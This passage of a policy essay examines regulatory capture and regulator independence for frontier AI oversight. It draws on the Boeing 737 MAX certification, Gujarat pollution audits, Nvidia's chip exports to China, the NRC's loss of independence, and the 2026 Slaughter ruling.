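*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks or foundations, and four with European experts. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

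| Form of influence | What companies do | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
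| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

Most of the interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French government official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped it.

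Most interviewees nevertheless did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against saying they had while the debate was still going on. Their counts show how many interviews in a small sample, chosen partly for convenience, mentioned each form of influence, but not how much that influence changed any law. The interviews took place before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about companies capturing enforcement.

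Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, treated capture as already happening. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists tactics they describe, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and the hiring of former policymakers. They also found many cases of large donations and of public officials owning shares in regulated companies. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, one of the most frequent patterns was "narrative capture", in which companies claim, for example, that regulation stifles innovation. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways. Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, would also require showing, for each law, that the tactics worked and that the public was worse off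 as a result.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law shows how difficult that can be. The company published a blueprint for regulating frontier AI on 2 June 2026, the same week two House members circulated their discussion draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint mainly proposes that Congress copy the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, displace the state laws, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

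Publishing a complete plan when legislators are looking for one is a clear example of agenda-setting. OpenAI would benefit from a single set of rules based on duties it already has to meet. The public might benefit too, if those duties are sound and the federal office enforces them well. But the former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law because their competitors then have to pay for them as well.

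CAISI has little money to form its own view. It receives about $15 million a year, according to Tech Times. The developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, takes in that much in about two hours. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years. That would have been enough to hire many more specialists, but still far less than the companies can spend.

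### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a dangerous flaw, largely because it relied on Boeing to examine its own work. Aviation is one of the most successful areas of safety regulation, and the FAA has far more experience than any AI office. The fullest account of the case is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

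Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the new model without simulator training, which would have cost airlines time and money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Its engineers therefore had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as a small change.

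The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to choose these engineers, who reported to it. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them, paid their salaries and decided their promotions, though they acted for the FAA. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

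The version of MCAS that FAA engineers first reviewed worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could also act on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

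In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the session, but none reported it to the agency.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after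 most other countries had done so.

Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars. Boeing would have saved money by being more careful, but its self-interest didn't protect passengers because its managers misjudged the danger, while the cost of delay was obvious to them.

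It is less clear how far the FAA had been captured. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but an agency can be deceived without being captured. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary had also concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound. But the House investigators found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, including how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Weak capture seems a fair description, because the FAA was still doing useful work but had given up much of its ability to notice when Boeing was hiding something.

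Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a large manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

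Congress kept delegation, mainly because replacing it would have been expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Delegated staff could still face retaliation after the reform. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised these employees in a way that made retaliation harder but did not rule it out.

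Like the FAA, AI regulators are likely to be tempted to delegate safety work to the companies they regulate, and to be less able to supervise it. The FAA could have understood MCAS if Boeing had given it the facts. Even full disclosure may not be enough for a regulator to understand a frontier model, because tests can miss a dangerous ability. A duty to disclose late changes would also help with AI, because a developer can alter a model after its main safety tests, much as Boeing altered MCAS after the FAA's first review.

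### Auditors whom companies choose and pay

Governments that lack staff often require companies to hire outside auditors. An auditor may have the necessary expertise, but it also wants the company to hire it again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this incentive matters in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution.

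The existing system had several safeguards. The state's pollution regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited how many plants each team could audit, and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and often paid them less than an honest audit would have cost.

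The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. For each plant in the first group, they picked an auditor at random and paid it a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants in the other group reported paying an average of about $480. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

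The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives, not simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

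Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues suggest this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Accurate information changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was prepared to act on it. It could order a plant's electricity cut off, and in the year before the experiment about 10% of the audited plants had lost their water or power this way.

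The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure precisely what each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor on a generous fixed fee can still take money from the plant if nobody re-checks the auditor's readings, and a randomly chosen auditor cannot do the work if the fee does not cover it. They also warn that auditors and re-checkers might start colluding over a longer period. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited a plant.

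### Audits in the federal AI bills

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, resembled Gujarat's old system in important ways. According to Broadband Breakfast, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. Tech Times reports that CAISI would have certified the auditors and received their results, and that the draft would have barred auditors from having ties to the companies they monitored.

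A ban on auditors owning shares in their clients doesn't stop them from wanting the clients' next contracts. An auditor that fails a developer's safeguards could expect the developer to hire someone else for the next audit. The Illinois audit rule has the same weakness, because a developer can decline to rehire a strict auditor.

In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act split its audit in two. Under the U.S. House text, a large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A licensed evaluator would also review the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The annual audit could not establish this because it would only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework.

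The July bill would also punish some kinds of leniency. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. That gives evaluators a good reason to put warnings in writing. But officials might not discover a lenient review until something had gone wrong, whereas Gujarat's re-checks could expose a false reading within weeks.

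Evaluators would also apply a vaguer standard. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could estimate the benefits optimistically without falsifying anything.

Representative Trahan's November revision adds a provision for the government to assign evaluators, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. This is the most important improvement in the proposals for preventing capture. The results from Gujarat suggest that the fee should also be set in advance and that a second team should regularly re-check the work, perhaps by repeating a sample of the tests on the same model. Assigning qualified evaluators at random would be safer than letting an official choose, because a developer or a politician could pressure the official.

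These reforms would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while only a few companies build frontier models and few outside organisations can test them properly. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings it may be better to assign an auditor for more than one year. Finally, two teams of skilled testers may honestly disagree about how much a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas measurements of the same chimney should be similar.

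Even an honest evaluator might achieve little under the July bill, because developers would not have to follow its recommendations. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants could lose their electricity. A comparable AI law would let the regulator order developers to fix serious problems that evaluators find, without waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Companies can also get a rule changed by influencing the politicians who oversee the regulator. Since 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Like safety requirements, these restrictions are meant to prevent serious harm, and they cost companies a great deal of money. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to relax them and built a close relationship with President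 Trump.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule under which it would decide applications to export such chips case by case, instead of reviewing them with a "presumption of denial" (Mayer Brown, 2026). The next day Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the chips. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because they have to enter the United States for testing, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

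The government presented the change as good for national security. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supplies for American customers, that the buyer screened its customers, and that an independent laboratory had tested the chips. The rule also barred military use and capped sales to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers, according to the Associated Press (2026).

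These conditions make the decision look more like a trade-off than a simple gift to Nvidia, but some are weaker than others. A laboratory can verify what a chip does but not what a buyer in China will use it for. The tariff also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is an odd incentive for a security control.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres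 abroad.

Nvidia lobbied for the change and the government then made it, but this does not prove the lobbying caused it. Trump may have had his own reasons, such as trade relations with China or the revenue. People also disagree about what the public interest required. Supporters of the sales think Chinese companies would otherwise build up their own chip industry faster, while opponents think the chips would strengthen China's military and its AI developers.

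The more serious allegations remain unproven. The New York Times reported that some approved buyers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership.

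## Regulators under political direction

Nvidia lobbied President Trump because the officials who license chip exports work for him. Legislators who don't want a safety decision to depend on one politician's priorities have often given it to an independent regulator. Creating such a regulator in the United States became much harder on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Court's reasoning covers almost every other federal regulator.

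### The parts of independence

An agency can be independent in some respects and not in others. Appointment rules determine how quickly a new government can change its leadership. If five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, and a president who inherits a hostile commission needs about three years to appoint a majority.

The rules on removal determine how freely a commissioner can act while in office. She can refuse a licence the president wants and keep her job if he can dismiss her only for neglect or misconduct. If he can dismiss her for any reason, she may grant the licence to avoid being dismissed.

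Politicians who cannot dismiss a regulator's leaders can still cut its budget, fund only some of its work, or insist on reviewing its draft rules. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has reviewed significant rules from ordinary federal departments under the same procedure since 1993, and can hold a rule back until the department changes it. Even without political interference, an agency that must both promote and police an industry has a reason to be lenient.

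Legal protection doesn't guarantee independence in practice. Maggetti (2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointment of chief executives to estimate how far politicians controlled agencies. They found that legal independence did predict actual independence, but that the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who must agree before a law can change also mattered. The two results are compatible because legal independence can make actual independence more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it.

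Legal independence is hard to score. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* examined 175 agencies worldwide and found that how an agency's executives are appointed, a standard item in such scores, was unrelated to the rest of its formal independence. One possible reason is that a government can appoint loyal people under almost any procedure, and has more incentive to do so when it cannot give them orders afterwards.

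### The American nuclear regulator

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the jobs of developing civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. By the early 1970s critics thought the development work had weakened the safety work. Public hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and that its managers had played down those doubts.

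Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act moved research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's five members need the Senate's consent and serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Only the commissioners can license a reactor. A separate panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews applications and publishes its advice.

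President Trump changed this arrangement with two executive orders. The first, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), dates from 18 February 2025 and applies to independent agencies in general. They must send significant rules to OIRA before publishing them, and their staff must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. The White House budget director may also bar them from spending money on particular activities, where the law allows.

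On 23 May 2025 Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so, and lists AI among the industries that need more electricity. The NRC must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. It must also rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, cut staff, reduce its advisory committee to the minimum the law requires, and consider economic and security benefits alongside safety.

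The licensing deadlines do not in themselves override safety requirements, because the commissioners can meet them by rejecting a reactor whose safety the applicant hasn't shown in time. But the deadlines leave the NRC less time to find problems, and commissioners who reject a reactor must be willing to displease the president.

Three weeks after the second order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House notified him by email. The administration did not accuse him of anything the statute recognised as grounds for removal. At a private meeting of former NRC commissioners and senior staff in February 2026, one participant said the dismissal had frightened people throughout the agency and would make commissioners more cautious about opposing the White House (Bowen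 and Ponangi, 2026, *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*).

Camacho also describes a growing role for the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power. Three serving officials told him that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. David Wright, the NRC's chair at the time, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had said at a meeting that the commission would more or less "rubber-stamp" reactors approved by other departments. Wright said he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the lawyer had only proposed simultaneous reviews. The commission has also lost more than 10% of its staff.

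White House review has often delayed rules despite the president's own wish for speed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) puts the average review at 70 days, including rules still waiting on 1 September. OIRA held a proposed rule on fusion machines for 211 days, but took only 11 to review a proposal to speed up licensing for reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already authorised. The second proposal carried out an explicit presidential instruction, but it was also simpler, so the difference does not prove favouritism.

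The review also hides part of the decision from the public. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if it and OIRA cannot agree on a rule. A participant in Bowen and Ponangi's meeting thought the law still requires a majority of the commissioners to approve any safety rule, but admitted that the public would not learn how such a dispute ended. The commission has also stopped publishing some of its members' votes, according to an expert quoted in Nuclear Newswire's *Nuclear EOs* (2026).

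### What has changed at the NRC by December 2026

By May 2026 the NRC was working on 33 sets of rules at once, compared with its usual three to six. In October it finished the faster procedure for reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. Critics feared that the procedure would replace the NRC's own judgement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the commission responded by adding a clause confirming that its safety standards still applied, and said it would continue to review each application independently.

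On 3 November the NRC published a rule that sets strict deadlines for hearings in which people contest a licence. It had dropped a proposal to restrict which non-lawyers could represent them, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later it published a rule that would narrow the advisory committee's work. The committee would no longer automatically review applications to extend a reactor's licence, or regularly assess the commission's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

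The NRC proposed its main overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight only in September, two months before the president's deadline for finishing it. The changes it made after public comment show that it can still revise its plans, but it has not yet publicly refused something the White House badly wanted.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2008 engineers at the power company TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences assumed a wave of about 6 metres. In 2009 TEPCO told the agency of a lower estimate, about 9 metres, but the agency did not order it to strengthen the plant. The company gave the agency the 15.7-metre figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant and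 disabled its cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. An independent regulator might not have prevented the meltdowns, however. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable, because the tsunami was so much larger than forecast that a sea wall built for the predicted wave would probably have failed. Critics of the ruling point out that TEPCO could also have made buildings watertight or moved emergency generators uphill.

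In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the industry ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law requires them to act independently. Parliament also restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority rejected a restart of the Tsuruga 2 reactor because an active fault might lie beneath it.

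The new authority still operates under political pressure. In 2023 the government wanted to let reactors run longer than 60 years. The authority approved the necessary rule changes by four votes to one. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new safety evidence justified them. But his vote and reasons were public, so anyone who agreed with him could hold the majority to account.

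### Slaughter and Cook

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases on presidential dismissals. The first concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Trump had dismissed her in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. A 1914 statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the court had upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

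In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot be responsible for officials he cannot remove. An agency uses executive power when it applies a law to private parties, for instance by writing binding rules, deciding cases itself or suing a company, all of which the FTC does.

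The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The same reasoning very likely applies to the NRC's commissioners, because the NRC issues rules and licences. The three dissenting justices objected that the Constitution does not mention a general removal power and that the founders had disagreed about it.

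The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve whom Trump had tried to dismiss over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes a 5–4 decision that upheld the governors' protection against removal without cause. The president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond, and a court can keep her in office while it considers the dispute. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or whether they would justify her removal.

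Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. Roberts, who also wrote the *Cook* opinion, distinguished the Federal Reserve by its history. In 1791 the first Congress created a national bank that presidents did not control, and a second bank followed in 1816. In his view the Federal Reserve continues that tradition of protecting monetary policy from politicians. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions.

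Important or technically difficult work therefore doesn't entitle a regulator to an exception. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) points out that the NRC, created in 1974, has no counterpart from the 1790s. An AI regulator wouldn't have one either, however dangerous the technology it oversaw.

### What Congress could still do for an AI regulator

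Congress can still write safety duties into a statute in enough detail for a court to enforce. A president could dismiss officials who insisted on those duties but couldn't repeal the statute. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. These protections help most when a statute contains a testable requirement, such as a list of evaluations that a developer must complete. If it asks only for "adequate" safeguards, judges will struggle to second-guess an agency's technical judgement.

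Congress can also change how a regulator reaches decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, with no more than three held by one party, and needed four votes to approve a model's release. A president who dismissed the two members from the other party would be left with three, too few to approve a release. To get one approved, the president would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement from outside the president's party.

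The same voting rule would backfire if models could go on sale without approval and the commission needed four votes to stop one. A president who opposed regulation could then leave the commission unable to act by dismissing two members. The law should therefore require a supermajority to permit a danger or waive a safeguard, but not to prevent harm. Even then, one or two members could block a safe model for partisan reasons. Courts might also strike down the limit on seats per party, which *Slaughter* did not address.

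*Slaughter* leaves room for bodies that have no executive power, including ones that investigate and inform Congress. Congress could create an AI testing office outside the president's control to evaluate models and publish the results. The office could not fine developers or stop a release. It might also need their consent to examine a model, since a court could decide that forcing a company to give access is an executive act. But if a president suppressed a regulator's warning, Congress and the public could still hear it from the testing office.

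The ruling does not affect state regulators, because it concerns the president's powers. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, so a governor cannot dismiss an attorney general for suing a developer. An attorney general who hopes for higher office still has political motives.

### Who directs the AI regulators

None of the bodies that now oversee frontier AI in Washington or Brussels has the legal independence that the NRC had before 2025.

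| | NRC before 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Proposed office in the Commerce Department | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with Senate consent | Commerce Department | Under Secretary appointed by the president | European Commission |
| Removal of leaders | Only for cause | Department can replace them | President can dismiss them at will | Commission can reassign them |
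| Budget | Congress, largely recovered through industry fees | Congress, through its parent agency | Congress | EU budget, through the Commission |
| Outside review of draft rules | None by the White House | Writes no binding rules | White House | Other Commission departments |
| Separate from promotion | Yes | No | No | No |

CAISI depends on the Commerce Department for almost everything. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, criticised the use of national security as a pretext for regulation, and told it to help guard against burdensome foreign rules on American technology. He did not need a vote in Congress. CAISI cannot forbid a release, so a politician who wants a model on the market has little reason to overrule it. But its test results can be inconvenient, and the department can decide what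 it tests.

The proposed Office of AI Security would have more power but little more independence. It would belong to the same department, which promotes American technology exports and granted the licences for Nvidia's chips. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order to stop a model, but political pressure is more likely to prevent an order than to produce one. Requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for rejecting a staff recommendation to stop a model would help, and would not restrict the president's power to dismiss officials.

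The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but it also supports European AI companies and research, and the Commission wants Europe to catch up with American and Chinese developers. The AI Act requires national regulators to use their powers independently but does not give the AI Office the same protection.

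Commissioners have some protection from national governments. The EU treaties bar them from taking instructions from any government, and the European Parliament needs a two-thirds majority of the votes cast to remove the Commission. An independent scientific panel can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, which would make it harder for officials to claim ignorance later. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

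The European commissioners who enforce rules on American companies serve alongside colleagues who negotiate trade with the United States. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission postponed a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns about American tariffs. It still imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Commissioners would probably argue harder over an order to withdraw a leading American AI model.

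### Should a safety regulator be independent?

One argument for independent regulators is that the benefits of approving a reactor or an AI model usually arrive quickly, while an accident may happen after the politicians who wanted it approved have left office. A participant in Bowen and Ponangi's meeting feared that this would be true of the changes at the NRC. Politicians who expect someone else to face the consequences will accept more risk than the public would.

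Supporters of political control reply that voters care about electricity bills and national defence as well as accidents, and that someone they can vote out should weigh these concerns. In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that people must know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Congress had also asked the NRC to consider more than safety. The 2024 ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties, required the agency to regulate efficiently without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power's benefits.

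This is a good reason to let elected politicians set the general level of acceptable risk, but a weaker one to let them decide whether a particular reactor meets it, because that is mainly a technical question. Accountability also requires voters to know what the president did. When OIRA changes a safety rule in private, voters cannot tell whether to blame him or the commissioners, so a signed, published instruction would be more democratic than a telephone call.

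Independence is also supposed to let officials follow the evidence without fearing for their jobs. Critics say these officials may be too cautious, because the public blames them for an accident but not for a useful reactor that was never built. In his second order, Trump complains that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and argues that pollution from other energy sources also harms people. Camacho reports that safety advocates instead blame cheap natural gas, a lack of finance and other factors that the NRC cannot control. Both explanations could be partly right, and the number of reactors alone is not enough to tell how much each one accounts for.

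The evidence that the NRC was slow is firmer. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein calculated that since 2019 commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60. Some delayed deliberately to block a policy. No president dismissed a commissioner for this, even though the law allowed removal for neglect of duty. Protecting commissioners from politicians can thus leave them facing no consequences for delay. But deadlines for votes would address this without giving the president control over how commissioners vote.

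Stein also disputes the belief that legal protection had made the NRC independent. Presidents chose commissioners to make rules stricter or looser, or to stop a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. Congress controlled its budget and sometimes reversed its policies. In 2011 four commissioners accused their chair, Gregory Jaczko, of intimidating staff. President Obama's aides quietly pressed Jaczko to resign instead of removing him. Stein concludes that the NRC was never wholly independent of politicians, and that Congress had designed it that way.

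Stein is right about the history, but dismissing commissioners gives a president a different kind of influence from appointing them. Shaping a commission through appointments takes several years and the Senate's agreement, while a president who can dismiss commissioners can do so in an evening, when they are considering a particular licence. Stein thinks the NRC's internal checks are important, including staff who write their own safety evaluations and the outside advisory committee. The November 2026 rule would reduce that committee's role just as the commissioners have lost their legal protection from dismissal.

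### Evidence on safety

Making a regulator independent does not necessarily make the public safer. Researchers who studied national competition agencies in the EU found that formal independence had no significant effect on consumer prices or foreign investment. Those outcomes are easier to measure than safety, but they are weak evidence about it. Before the Fukushima disaster, a regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power ignored a warning, but we cannot estimate from one disaster how often independence would prevent others.

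Some safety regulators have also succeeded without much legal independence. The Federal Aviation Administration belongs to the Transportation Department, and American air travel is extremely safe despite the agency's failure over the 737 MAX. The FDA was part of an ordinary government department when Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide. She had expertise, legal authority to demand more evidence, and superiors who did not overrule her. An AI regulator could have all of these under a president who wanted it to succeed, so legal independence matters most when the president does not.

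The Regulatory Review argues that *Slaughter* has already made a nuclear accident more likely unless courts, Congress, insurers and the industry respond. This is plausible, since an overworked agency now faces more pressure to approve unfamiliar designs. But no accident data could confirm it yet, because the first final rules under Trump's second order are months old and reactors licensed under them will take years to build.

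It may take decades to learn from accidents whether political direction of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made reactors less safe. The NRC aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. If each of America's roughly 94 reactors had exactly that risk, the chance of at least one such accident in ten years would be about 9%. If weaker regulation doubled the risk, it would be about 17%. A decade without an accident would therefore be likely either way. Researchers could learn sooner by checking, for instance, whether the commission ever rejects a reactor that the White House supports and how often it overrules its own safety staff.

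## Safety laws that are delayed, weakened or displaced

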